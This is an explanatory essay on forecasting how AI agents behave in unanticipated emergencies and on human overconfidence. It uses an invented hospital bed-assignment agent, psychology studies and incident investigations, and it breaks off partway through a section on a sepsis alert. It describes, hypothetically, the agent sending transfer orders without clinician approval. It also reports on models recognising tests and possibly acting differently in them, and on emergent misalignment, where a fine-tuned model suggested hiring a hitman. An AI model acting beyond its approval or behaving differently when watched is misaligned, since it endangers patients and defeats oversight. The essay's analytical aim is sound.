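# Predicting how AI systems will behave in unanticipated circumstances: human overconfidence and the use of forecasting for emergencies

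## Predicting an AI system's behaviour in circumstances nobody planned for

People who build, run or regulate AI systems depend on predictions about what those systems will do. Most of these predictions concern ordinary use and are soon confirmed or refuted. A few concern situations that nobody prepared the system for, such as a rare emergency or two unusual events at once. People must then predict the system's behaviour without having seen it in such a situation, or judge someone else's claim about it, as a regulator does when a vendor promises that a product "fails safely".

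Predicting behaviour in unplanned circumstances matters most for agents, AI systems that take actions through tools or other software as well as answering questions, because a bad action can take effect before anyone reviews it. People tend to be more confident in these predictions than their record warrants. To be checked, a prediction must first be stated in a form that could turn out wrong, and many predictions about AI systems never are. Checking it then means listing its assumptions and the situations in which they would fail, staging those situations, turning the results into failure rates, estimating probabilities for whatever cannot be staged, and using the forecasts to prepare for emergencies.

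### An invented example: the bed-assignment agent

A hypothetical hospital group uses an agent to assign beds and order transfers between wards and sites. The agent proposes each move, a clinician approves or refuses it, and the agent should send the order only after approval. It makes 200,000 decisions a year. In the 3,000 tests the group ran before launch, the agent never moved a patient without approval. The staff who run it say that it waits for approval, which is a reasonable claim given those results.

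Then a train crash sends dozens of casualties to one of the hospitals during a network outage. The outage cuts the link clinicians use to send approvals, but the agent can still reach the bed and transport systems. None of the 3,000 tests combined the two events. The agent might hold every request until the link returns, treat an approval from earlier that morning as covering a new move, or send the orders and flag them for review afterwards.

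The staff expect the agent to wait, but that may not be the best outcome. If it holds every request, casualties may be left in corridors when a few transfers would have freed beds for them. The forecast is only about what the agent will do. Whether the hospital wants the agent to do that is a separate question, which is easier to settle once the forecast is written down.

### Inside and outside the design conditions

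A system's design conditions are the range of situations for which its makers built and tested it. Vehicle engineers formalise this idea as the operational design domain, the specific conditions under which a driving system should function. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that engineers have often relied on a human operator to stay within those conditions, as a pilot does by avoiding extreme weather. A driverless car has to enforce the limits itself, and it needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly takes it outside them. The hospital agent is in a similar but worse position, because it had human supervisors and the outage removed them.

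A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system met in training or testing and those it meets in use. Some shifts are expected. A hospital that opens a children's ward, for example, knows that its patients will change. But any shift makes past behaviour a weaker guide to future behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) formally states that even when a system is competent and acts optimally, its observed behaviour only partly determines what it will do in a new environment.

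Predictions about circumstances nobody planned for rely on assumptions. A critical assumption is a belief about the system or its surroundings that, if false, would make the expected behaviour unlikely. The term is similar to one in *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), which describes a method that the research institute RAND developed for the United States Army. Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's operations or plans, and count it as important if its negation would significantly change them. They add that organisations rarely write such assumptions down.

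One unwritten assumption in the hospital group is that a clinician can always answer within a few minutes. A software team can easily overlook it because it concerns the phones and the network, not the model inside the agent. The car industry's standard on this subject, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers the equivalent problem in vehicles. Its scope includes communication with a back office that can affect the vehicle's decisions and lead to a safety hazard.

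### Never thinking of it, and being too sure about it

An unanticipated circumstance is a situation outside the design conditions that the people responsible either never considered or considered and dismissed. In both cases, they have no test and no plan when the situation occurs. In one version of the hospital story, nobody considered that a mass-casualty event and a network outage could happen together. In another, a nurse raised that combination in a planning meeting, an engineer replied that the agent always waits, and the group discussed it no further.

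The two mistakes need different fixes. The ISO standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether anyone knows of the scenario and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the aim is to shrink the set of scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous. If a group never thought of the crash and the outage happening together, that scenario belongs to this set, and a wider search might find it. The group whose engineer dismissed the nurse's question knew of the scenario but wrongly classed it as harmless. Searching for new scenarios won't correct that mistake, because the scenario is already on the list. That group needs to go back to its prediction and reconsider how certain it should be.

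Scoring forecasts helps only with scenarios that someone considered but misjudged, because even an excellent forecaster has no record on questions that nobody asked.

Still, the two failures probably make each other worse. *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) proposes that a person's confidence depends heavily on how they evaluate missing evidence. The engineer in the meeting remembered 3,000 clean tests. If he had asked what those tests left out, he would have noticed that none of them cut the approval link during a major incident, and he might have answered the nurse less quickly.

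### Emergencies for the system and emergencies for people

An exigent scenario is an emergency in which a person or machine must act before there is time for normal deliberation. Sometimes the system itself faces the emergency. Koopman and Widen describe a group of robotaxis that stranded themselves when a concert elsewhere overloaded the mobile phone network. In other cases, people must react quickly to something the system has done. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. A robotaxi that cannot handle a situation may stop to avoid a crash, leaving the crew of a fire engine behind it with another urgent problem.

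The hospital case is an example of both. The agent has pending moves but no approvals, and the ward staff don't know whether the agent is sending orders.

Prediction has to come first in each situation. Once the agent is in the emergency, nobody can consult it, retrain it or argue with it. The group can influence it only beforehand, through the permissions it gives the agent and the default it sets for a lost connection, and it can choose those sensibly only with some idea of what the agent would otherwise do. The staff can use only the responses they already have. A trigger is a condition agreed in advance that sets off a prepared response. For example, if the approval link has been down for five minutes during a declared major incident, ward managers take over bed moves by telephone and technicians withdraw the agent's right to send orders.

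That preparation depends on the forecast. A group that is nearly certain the agent will wait should prepare mainly for blocked beds, while one that gives waiting a 60% chance also has to prepare for patients arriving on wards that did not expect them.

### Three forms of overconfidence

Overconfidence means being more certain of predictions than their record of success warrants. Researchers have used the word for three different errors. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes them using the example of a student taking a ten-question quiz.

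*Overestimation* is thinking one did better than one did. The student believes she got five answers right and got three.

*Overplacement* is an exaggerated belief in one's rank. For example, a student guesses that she got the best score in the class, when half the class beat her.

*Overprecision* is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for a number, such as the length of the Nile, and a range they are 90% sure contains it. In the studies Moore and Healy cite, those ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

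People can overestimate their own performance while underestimating how they compare with others. Moore and Healy gave 82 participants 18 quizzes each. On the hard quizzes, participants got an average of 0.71 answers right but believed they had got 1.50. On the easy ones, they got 8.86 and believed they had got 8.64. Yet people tend to think they are worse than others at hard tasks and better than others at easy ones. Modesty about rank is therefore poor evidence that someone judges their own performance accurately. An engineer who admits that a rival firm understands its agents better may still overestimate how well she understands her own.

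Overprecision matters most for predictions about AI systems, because the damage comes from the certainty attached to a prediction such as "it will wait". *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* calls it the most durable and least understood form of overconfidence. Moore and Healy define overestimation for a person's own performance, but the term can be stretched slightly to cover a team that overrates the reliability of an agent it built. Overplacement matters when someone must choose whose forecast to act on, for instance when the vendor and the ward managers disagree, but it has little effect on the content of either forecast.

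On Moore and Healy's analysis, overestimation and overprecision cannot be told apart when a person gives a probability for a single yes-or-no question. Someone who is too sure that the agent will wait overrates both the agent and their own knowledge of it, and no later outcome can show which error was responsible. Moore and Healy's remedy is to ask about a set of cases. Suppose the hospital group plans 20 staged runs of the crash and the outage. An engineer predicts that the agent will wait in 18 of them, and is almost sure the number will fall between 17 and 19. A sceptical ward manager predicts 6, and is almost sure of 5 to 7. The agent waits in 12. The engineer overestimated the agent and the manager underestimated it, but both were overprecise, so distrusting a system does not prevent overconfidence in one's predictions about it.

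### From "it will wait" to a forecast

The prediction "It will wait for approval" cannot be scored as worded, because two honest people could look at the same night's events and disagree about whether it came true. A forecast needs a defined behaviour, the conditions under which it applies, a period, and someone who decides the outcome. A forecast for the invented hospital group might look like this.

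| Part | What the group writes down |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The agent sends no bed or transfer order unless the log already holds an approval, for that patient and that move, from a clinician with authority over the ward. |
| Conditions | The hospital has declared a mass-casualty incident; the approval link has been down for ten minutes; the agent can still send orders; at least one move is waiting for approval; the agent runs the present software version. |
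| Period | The forecast covers the time from the moment all the conditions hold until the link returns or four hours pass. It lapses if the conditions do not arise within twelve months. |
| Who decides | The group's patient-safety officer, who does not report to the team that runs the agent, rules from the order log within two weeks. |

To this the forecaster adds a number, say 95%.

Most of the forecast's precision comes from its small clauses. Without "at least one move is waiting", the forecast could come true simply because the agent had nothing to do. Without the software version, a later update could change the agent while the old forecast still applied. The behaviour clause settles a likely dispute in advance. If a doctor approves a move by telephone and a nurse types it in an hour later, the forecast fails because the log did not contain the approval when the order went out. A group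 that thinks this too strict can write a different rule, provided it does so before the event.

The same list applies to other people's claims. A regulator who hears that a product fails safely can ask the vendor to fill in the four parts and give a probability, because the claim is not a prediction until the vendor can do so.

### Scoring the forecast

The usual measure for forecasts of this kind is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which means the forecaster was completely certain and wrong every time.

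Suppose that under the stated conditions the agent waits 60% of the time. A forecaster who says 95% misses by 0.05 when the agent waits and by 0.95 when it does not. Her expected score is

0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.0015 + 0.3610 = 0.3625.

A colleague who says 60% can expect

0.6 × 0.40² + 0.4 × 0.60² = 0.0960 + 0.1440 = 0.24.

Someone who shrugs and says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. In this case confident expertise does considerably worse than a shrug.

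If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which rearranges to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term comes from the agent's own variability, and no forecaster can reduce it without learning more about when the agent waits. The second term is the penalty for stating the wrong number. Here it is 0.35², or 0.1225, which is the gap between the two forecasters' expected scores. The penalty vanishes only when *f* equals *p*, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. The penalty also applies to excessive caution. If the agent in fact waits 95% of the time, the forecaster who says 95% expects 0.0475 and the one who says 60% expects 0.17.

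Brier (1950) designed the measure to have this property. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, he wanted a score that gave weather forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they thought. His original version adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. Halving it gives the version used here. Moore and Healy used the same arithmetic to pay participants for predicting their quiz scores. Their payment formula equals two dollars minus Brier's original score.

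Brier's paper also shows the difference between a good score and good calibration. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, calibration was poor at the top of the scale, where rain followed only half of the forecasts of 80% or more. But good calibration alone is not enough. In another set of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21 on the halved scale. The actual forecasts scored better, at 0.095, because they separated wet periods from dry ones. For the hospital group, the equivalent skill would be distinguishing outages in which the agent waits from those in which it does not.

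Forecast scores can still mislead in two ways. First, a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If the agent waits 60% of the time, then 60% of the time a forecaster who gave waiting a 95% chance will look better than one who gave it 60%. Second, a forecast that leaves out the conditions can score very well just because the event is rare. If the crash and the outage coincide in one year out of a hundred, the chance that they coincide this year and the agent then moves someone without approval is 0.4%. A forecaster who is 99.6% confident that this won't happen this year can expect a score of about 0.004, almost all of which reflects the rarity of the event. The hospital needs a forecast of what the agent will do if the crash and the outage coincide.

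Unanticipated circumstances arise so seldom that most outcomes will have to come from stress tests, which put a system into situations chosen because they might break its assumptions. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, complicates these tests because it may change what the model does. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

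That measures an ability, and a model that can recognise a test may not necessarily behave differently in one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. Nobody knows in advance whether the bed-assignment agent would act differently if it recognised a test. The forecast's conditions should therefore state whether the outage is staged or real, and a forecaster may well want to give a different number for each.

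## How far people overrate their predictions

The hospital engineer who gives waiting a 95% chance may be right, but whether a manager should accept his figure depends on how accurate such figures usually are. The longest record comes from psychologists' studies of a related task, predicting what another person will do in a given situation. The record on machines is shorter, and much of it covers only what people did or how surprised they were, without probabilities that could be scored.

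### Predicting other people

Dunning, Griffin and colleagues (1990), in *The overconfidence effect in social prediction*, ran five studies in which people predicted how a specific peer would respond to various situations. Each situation had two possible responses, so random guessing would be right about half the time. Participants chose one and stated the probability that they were correct. The situations included hypothetical dilemmas, contrived laboratory situations and everyday behaviour. Some participants made predictions about a roommate, others about someone they had interviewed.

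Accuracy fell well short of confidence for every type of item, for both roommates and interviewees. To test whether people were just using percentages loosely, the researchers let participants in the fifth study choose between betting on their prediction and betting on a simple chance event. Someone who really believes her prediction is 80% likely to be right should bet on it rather than on a draw that wins 70% of the time, but should switch to the draw if it wins 90% of the time. The choices suggested that the stated probabilities reflected what people believed.

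The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* combines these studies with related work by Vallone and colleagues, in which people also predicted their own behaviour. Across more than 10,000 judgments, people were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15 percent. If that means percentage points, people who were 80% sure on average would have been right 65% to 70% of the time. The textbook also notes that overconfidence is unrelated to intelligence and that people are not always overconfident.

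Under the scoring rule from the previous section, a forecaster who is always 10 to 15 points too high receives a penalty of only 0.01 to 0.0225. But Dunning and colleagues found that people were generally more overconfident the more confident they were, so the average gap probably understates the error in predictions made with 95% confidence.

People were also most likely to be overconfident when they predicted against the base rate, which is how often people in general give a response. Suppose that 80% of students would return a lost wallet, and a student is 75% sure that her roommate would keep it. The base rate implies odds of 4 to 1 against the roommate keeping the wallet, but the student's prediction implies odds of 3 to 1 in favour. To justify that prediction, what she knows about her roommate would have to be 12 times as likely to be true of someone who would keep the wallet as of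 someone who would return it, and few impressions of a roommate are that informative.

The hospital group's 3,000 clean tests give it a base rate for the wrong situation. The group needs to know how often comparable agents wait when approvals stop arriving in a major incident, and it doesn't have that figure.

### The picture behind a prediction

To predict what someone will do, a person first has to imagine the situation, and psychologists call this imagined version a construal. For example, someone predicting whether a colleague will object in a meeting imagines a certain number of people and a certain mood. The colleague will respond to the actual meeting, which may be different.

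In another 1990 paper, Griffin, Dunning and Ross argue that people are overconfident partly because they treat their own picture of a situation as if it were the situation, and so allow too little for the chance that the picture is wrong.

A calculation for the invented hospital shows how much this can matter. The engineer imagines that when the link fails, the agent receives an error message for each request, and he is 95% sure that it would then wait. But the network might also accept the requests and return nothing, so that the agent's log shows a delivered request and a clinician who is slow to answer. Say the engineer would give waiting only a 40% chance in that version, and would put the chance of his own version at 70% if anyone asked. His overall probability should be

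0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.665 + 0.120 = 0.785.

When the forecaster says 95%, he is giving the probability for the outage he has imagined. He may know the agent well and still be overconfident because he has not considered a question about the network.

People tend to overestimate how many others share their beliefs and habits, a bias called the false consensus effect. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports that the effect was larger for questions that left more room for interpretation. This would be expected if people interpret a question in their own way and assume everyone else interprets it the same way. The finding also suggests that vague predictions are riskier than precise ones, although the study measured how widely people thought others shared their choices, not how confident they were in a forecast.

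The most famous failed prediction about behaviour probably comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. People who heard the procedure described expected about 0.1% of volunteers to continue to the end, but 65% did in the best-known version. The penalty for forecasting 0.1% for any one volunteer is (0.65 − 0.001)², or about 0.42, which is roughly 20 to 40 times the penalty for the ordinary gap.

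The comparison calls for some caution because Milgram's poll was informal and obedience varied widely between versions of the experiment. The same forecast would have been much closer for some versions. The construal account fits the result fairly well, since reading about an experimenter is very different from having one in the room, but the poll did not test it. Milgram's case is also famous partly because the forecast was so far off.

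### Causes missing from the list

A person can also picture a situation correctly and still overlook some of the ways it could go wrong. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees* using a fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible causes into branches. Their tree covered the reasons a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and all other problems.

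One group saw a full tree diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, imagined 100 such failures, and divided them among the branches. Another group did the same with a tree from which the researchers had removed three main branches. The share of the removed branches should have moved to "all other problems", but that category grew by only half the correct amount among experienced mechanics, and people who were not mechanics did worse.

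Suppose people who see the full tree assign 40 of the 100 cases to the three branches and 8 to "all other problems". When the three branches are removed, "all other problems" should rise to 48. If it rises by only half as much as it should, it reaches 28, and the other 20 cases are assigned to the remaining branches. People would then overestimate the importance of the listed causes and underestimate how often unlisted ones occur.

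*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not fully adjust for missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested roughly three possible explanations for this error: the missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which causes belong in which branch (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Each explanation calls for a different response. If credibility is to blame, for example, a polished hazard list from a respected vendor could make a hospital less likely to look for other hazards itself.

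The fault-tree experiment compared groups of people with each other, not with repair records. It therefore shows that people's estimates depend too much on the list in front of them, but not that the full tree gave the right answer. Dividing a category more finely might also inflate its share. The dependence on the list is still a problem for the hospital group, whose tests have a similar gap. The result also fits the proposal by Walters and colleagues about confidence and missing evidence, since even mechanics underestimated how much was missing from the tree, though they knew the subject well.

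### Drivers who expected the car to act

Predictions about machines can fail in the same ways. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), a test-track study of driver assistance, comes closest to an emergency. In it, 106 people sat behind the wheel and supervised a car that appeared to drive itself. The car followed another one very reliably for 30 minutes around a rural track, at up to 70 km/h. Then the car in front swerved, revealing either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag in the lane. The drivers had about three seconds to react, though they could have glimpsed the object earlier, on a bend.

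In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers received brief instructions and the car braked by itself. In the other two, the car did nothing, and 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object, although all 76 had been warned. Sixteen had read a manual about the system's limits and their duty to supervise, and 5 of them crashed. The other 60 had received half an hour of training, which covered the fact that the car did not detect objects on the road, and 16 of them crashed.

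The researchers had expected that drivers who kept watching the road would be ready to intervene, so they issued reminders to anyone who looked away. The reminders worked, but in the experiment with the manual, all five drivers who crashed had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. Requiring trained drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help either, since 9 of the 30 with that requirement crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 without it. Attention still played some part, as 38% of the trained drivers who crashed glanced away in those last seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the object.

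The main problem seems to have been that drivers wrongly predicted what the car would do. One explained, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag." Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reanalysed the 76 drives and found that drivers with high trust in the car generally reacted later or not at all, and that only high-trust drivers crashed. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, but 74% of those who did not crash had also expected it to act or been unsure. Many drivers evidently had some faith in the car and steered anyway.

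Several drivers said they trusted the car because it had kept its lane and its distance without error, but that was poor evidence of how it would respond to garbage bags. In the first experiment, most drivers did not intervene, and the most common reason they gave was that they trusted the car. They were right, because it braked, but they could not have known from half an hour of smooth driving whether the car would brake.

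The study has limits. All the drivers worked for Volvo Cars, which made the car, although none developed driving automation. They knew they were in an experiment, with test leaders in the car and no other traffic, and some said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. They rated their trust after the event, so drivers who had just hit something might have wanted to blame the car, and hindsight bias can distort anyone's memory of what they expected. With only 76 drivers, the true crash rate under these conditions could plausibly be anything from about 19% to 39%.

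Nobody asked the drivers beforehand how likely they thought the car was to act, so the study cannot show how well calibrated they were. Their behaviour gives a rough clue. If a crash on a real road is 100 times as bad as a needless swerve, a driver should rely on the car only when at least 99% sure that it will act. A driver who does nothing is therefore either extremely confident or not weighing the risks at all, and three seconds leaves little time to weigh them.

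### Guessing where a language model will succeed

The drivers extended their trust from one skill to another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied the same habit in how people judge language models such as GPT-4. They collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise after seeing what a model gets right or wrong, across 79 tasks from MMLU and BIG-Bench, two large collections of test questions. Someone who sees a model answer a physics question correctly might become more confident that it can do arithmetic.

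These generalisations were consistent enough for software to predict. The pattern fits other people fairly well, since someone who can do hard physics can usually add, but it may not fit a language model. Vafa and colleagues found that more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences.

A stronger model can do worse in use than a weaker one, as some invented numbers show. A weak model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. Users don't trust it, so they give it only 20 questions, and it gets 19 right. A stronger model answers 85 of the 100 correctly. Impressed users give it 90 questions, and it gets 77 right and 13 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses ten, the weak model finishes with 19 − 10 = 9 points and the strong one with 77 − 130 = −53. The strong model scores lower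 because users' confidence has grown faster than its reliability.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models answer many more such questions correctly, so the 2024 results can't be treated as measurements of current systems. Fewer mistakes would shrink the problem if people's trust stayed the same, but trust usually grows as well. Data on older models can't show whether people can now tell better where the remaining mistakes are. The tasks were also test questions with known answers, which are very different from an agent's task of sending transfer orders during a train crash.

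### A result that surprised researchers

Specialists can be wrong about models too. The usual example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it misbehave broadly. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe their discovery of it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, using 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

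As intended, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user complained about a husband, for example, it suggested hiring a hitman. On a selected set of questions, another model judged 20% of its answers to be misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. With GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate rose to about 50%.

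The same insecure code did not produce similar misbehaviour when the user in the training data explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, not only the code itself. If so, anyone who thought of the training as a lesson in bad programming misunderstood it, and would have been looking for bad programs.

Experts the team surveyed before publishing found the result highly unexpected, and the journal article describes the findings as surprising even to researchers in the field. This is good evidence that the field lacked a reliable way to predict what fine-tuning would do, but much weaker evidence of overconfidence. An expert might call the result "highly unexpected" after giving it a 1% chance or a 20% chance, or without ever having thought about it. Measuring overconfidence would require the number of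 experts, the exact question, and the probabilities they gave for this result and for more ordinary ones.

A fair test of a field's calibration has to include ordinary results, because surprising ones attract more attention. Suppose perfectly calibrated experts give the unsurprising outcome a 95% chance in each of 200 experiments. Ten of the experiments will surprise them. If only those ten become well known, the experts will seem to have been wrong every time, even though their probabilities were right.

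Some readers said the result was unremarkable, because a model that learns one kind of bad answer should be expected to drift towards related kinds. This explanation is reasonable and may be correct, but they offered it after the event, so it is not a forecast. To show that they had foreseen the result, they would have to produce predictions they made beforehand, including how large the effect would be and when it would not appear.

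It is also somewhat unclear exactly what the experts failed to foresee, because the effect has appeared repeatedly but its size and stability are less certain. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models tested became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three datasets, even when their earlier training had been designed to make them better behaved. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data. Differences in the length of the answers accounted for most of an apparent cure, in which a few good examples seemed to correct the models almost immediately.

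The headline rates also depend on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that two models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways. *Position* (2026) reports an experiment in fine-tuning on data that expressed unusual but harmless preferences. After training on odd aesthetic tastes, 54 of 918 coherent answers were misaligned (5.9%), and after training on scatological tastes, 47 of 1,039 were (4.5%). An earlier study that used deliberately misaligned code had found 4%. At least some of the effect may therefore come from unusual training in general, and an expert who doubted that insecure code in particular could cause it may have been less wrong than the 20% figure implies.

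Researchers have since begun trying to predict the effect from the training data. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses ratings of, for example, how far a dataset teaches a coherent bad character or a broad disregard for rules. This became possible only after someone had seen and named the effect. Before that, a developer could thoroughly check for insecure code and have no reason to test the model on unrelated topics, such as husbands.

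### Underrating what a system can do

People also underrate AI systems. Someone who sees a chatbot fail at a simple sum may wrongly conclude that it cannot help with a contract. These studies therefore don't show that people always expect too much of AI.

But underrating a system's abilities can make people too sure that it is safe. Suppose the hospital's engineer doubts that the agent could find an old approval in the morning's log and apply it to a new transfer. He will then be more confident that the agent will wait, because he can't think of anything else it might do. Many of the experts surprised by emergent misalignment may have similarly underrated how far a narrow lesson could spread.

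### What carries over to an agent in an emergency

None of these studies directly measured overconfidence about AI in emergencies. Doing so would mean asking people how likely an AI system is to act in various ways in an emergency, then comparing their answers with what it did. Dunning and colleagues collected probability estimates, but about people in mostly ordinary situations. Victor and colleagues staged something like an emergency with a machine, but recorded actions and later explanations, not probabilities. Vafa and colleagues studied AI systems answering test questions, and the expert survey concerned a laboratory finding.

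Together, these studies give good reason to expect overconfidence but little basis for estimating its size. The error has appeared in students, trained drivers and, when causes were missing from a list, experienced mechanics. The hospital has the same conditions that encouraged it: high confidence, a single picture of the situation, an incomplete list of causes and a long run of good performance on something slightly different.

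Lowering the engineer's 95% by the average gap of 10 to 15 points gives 80% to 85%, which is probably a better guess. But that average comes from thousands of predictions about people, and it may not apply to one very confident prediction about software. If the agent would wait 60% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, the corrected figure would still be at least 20 points too high.

A direct study would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask the people who run several different agents to estimate the probability of different agent behaviors in the same set of staged emergencies, before any of the tests are run. The set would need to include emergencies that the agents handle well, because otherwise the most pessimistic forecaster would always score best.

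## Deployments in which an unstated assumption failed

Until someone runs such a study, most evidence about systems in real use comes from investigations of particular failures. Five of these failures, from 2018 to 2026, have good enough records to show what people assumed, what proved them wrong and, in most cases, whether anyone had foreseen the problem. The first involves flight software without machine learning, but the investigators documented the assumptions behind it in unusual detail.

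### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and in some conditions these pushed the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added a software function called MCAS. When either of two sensors showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if that sensor's reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

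The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US transport accident investigator, lists Boeing's assumptions about unintended MCAS activation in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing expected pilots to recognise the movement easily, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, and follow the procedures they had memorised. It drew these assumptions from the guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, and used them for all its models. The passage about immediate action does not specify a time in seconds.

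Because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it classed an unwanted activation as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic". This grade determined how strict the design's safety requirements were. Boeing also tested the situation with pilots in a simulator, but its engineers moved the simulated tail directly, without the false sensor reading that might cause the movement in flight. The pilots therefore did not get the other alarms that such a reading sets off.

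On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered nearly every push, but the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA described these symptoms in an emergency directive and told pilots to cut the power to the tail control and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar false reading, and 157 people died. The flight data suggest that its crew used the cut-off switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance, and the power seems to have been restored before the final dive.

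The NTSB also looked at the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, on which a different crew had the same fault and landed safely. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alarm that might accompany a fault, as well as the unwanted movement. When the NTSB published this advice, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said it addressed the gap between the assumptions and the crews' experience and did not analyse the pilots' actions.

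The general problem was known before MCAS existed. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry reported that manufacturers needed better ways to establish how people respond to failures, and that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a given design. Boeing put its assumption about pilots in writing but left unstated that they would face the movement of the tail without several other alarms going off at once.

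### Uber's test car in Tempe

In 2018 Uber was testing self-driving software in modified Volvo cars on public roads in Arizona. Its engineers had not accounted for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, according to an NTSB report quoted in Fortune (2019). Uber also relied on an operator in the driver's seat to step in if the software failed. Because Uber knew the software was unfinished, it depended more on the operator than on the software.

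On the night of 18 March, Elaine Herzberg pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe where there was no crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 45 mph, and its sensors detected her from roughly 100 metres away, 5.6 seconds before impact. NTSB investigators found that the software classed her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and that it did not correctly predict her path. The software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car could no longer avoid her within the braking limits Uber had set.

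Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, and had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. This left emergency braking to the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the car struck and killed Herzberg, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Predicting how such a system will behave also requires knowing how often operators are attentive. The NTSB calls long distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, and the trained drivers on Volvo's test track showed that even people who watch the road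 may wait too long for the car to act. Uber had nonetheless removed the second operator from its cars, and it rarely checked how the remaining one behaved, though it had the means to do so.

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention as they drove and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

Uber employed operators because it expected the software to fail in some way, but the NTSB found that the company had not adequately managed the risk. Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for such tests, so no official had to ask what the car would do if someone crossed in the middle of a block.

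### A sepsis alert in the first weeks of COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model is a program that scores hospital patients for their sepsis risk and alerts staff when a score passes a threshold. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hundreds of American hospitals used it.

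A hospital that sets the alert threshold also decides, in effect, how many alerts its nurses will have to answer. That number will stay about the same only while patients are roughly as ill as they were when the hospital set the threshold. Few hospitals would think to write down this assumption, because the mix of patients on a large ward usually changes slowly.

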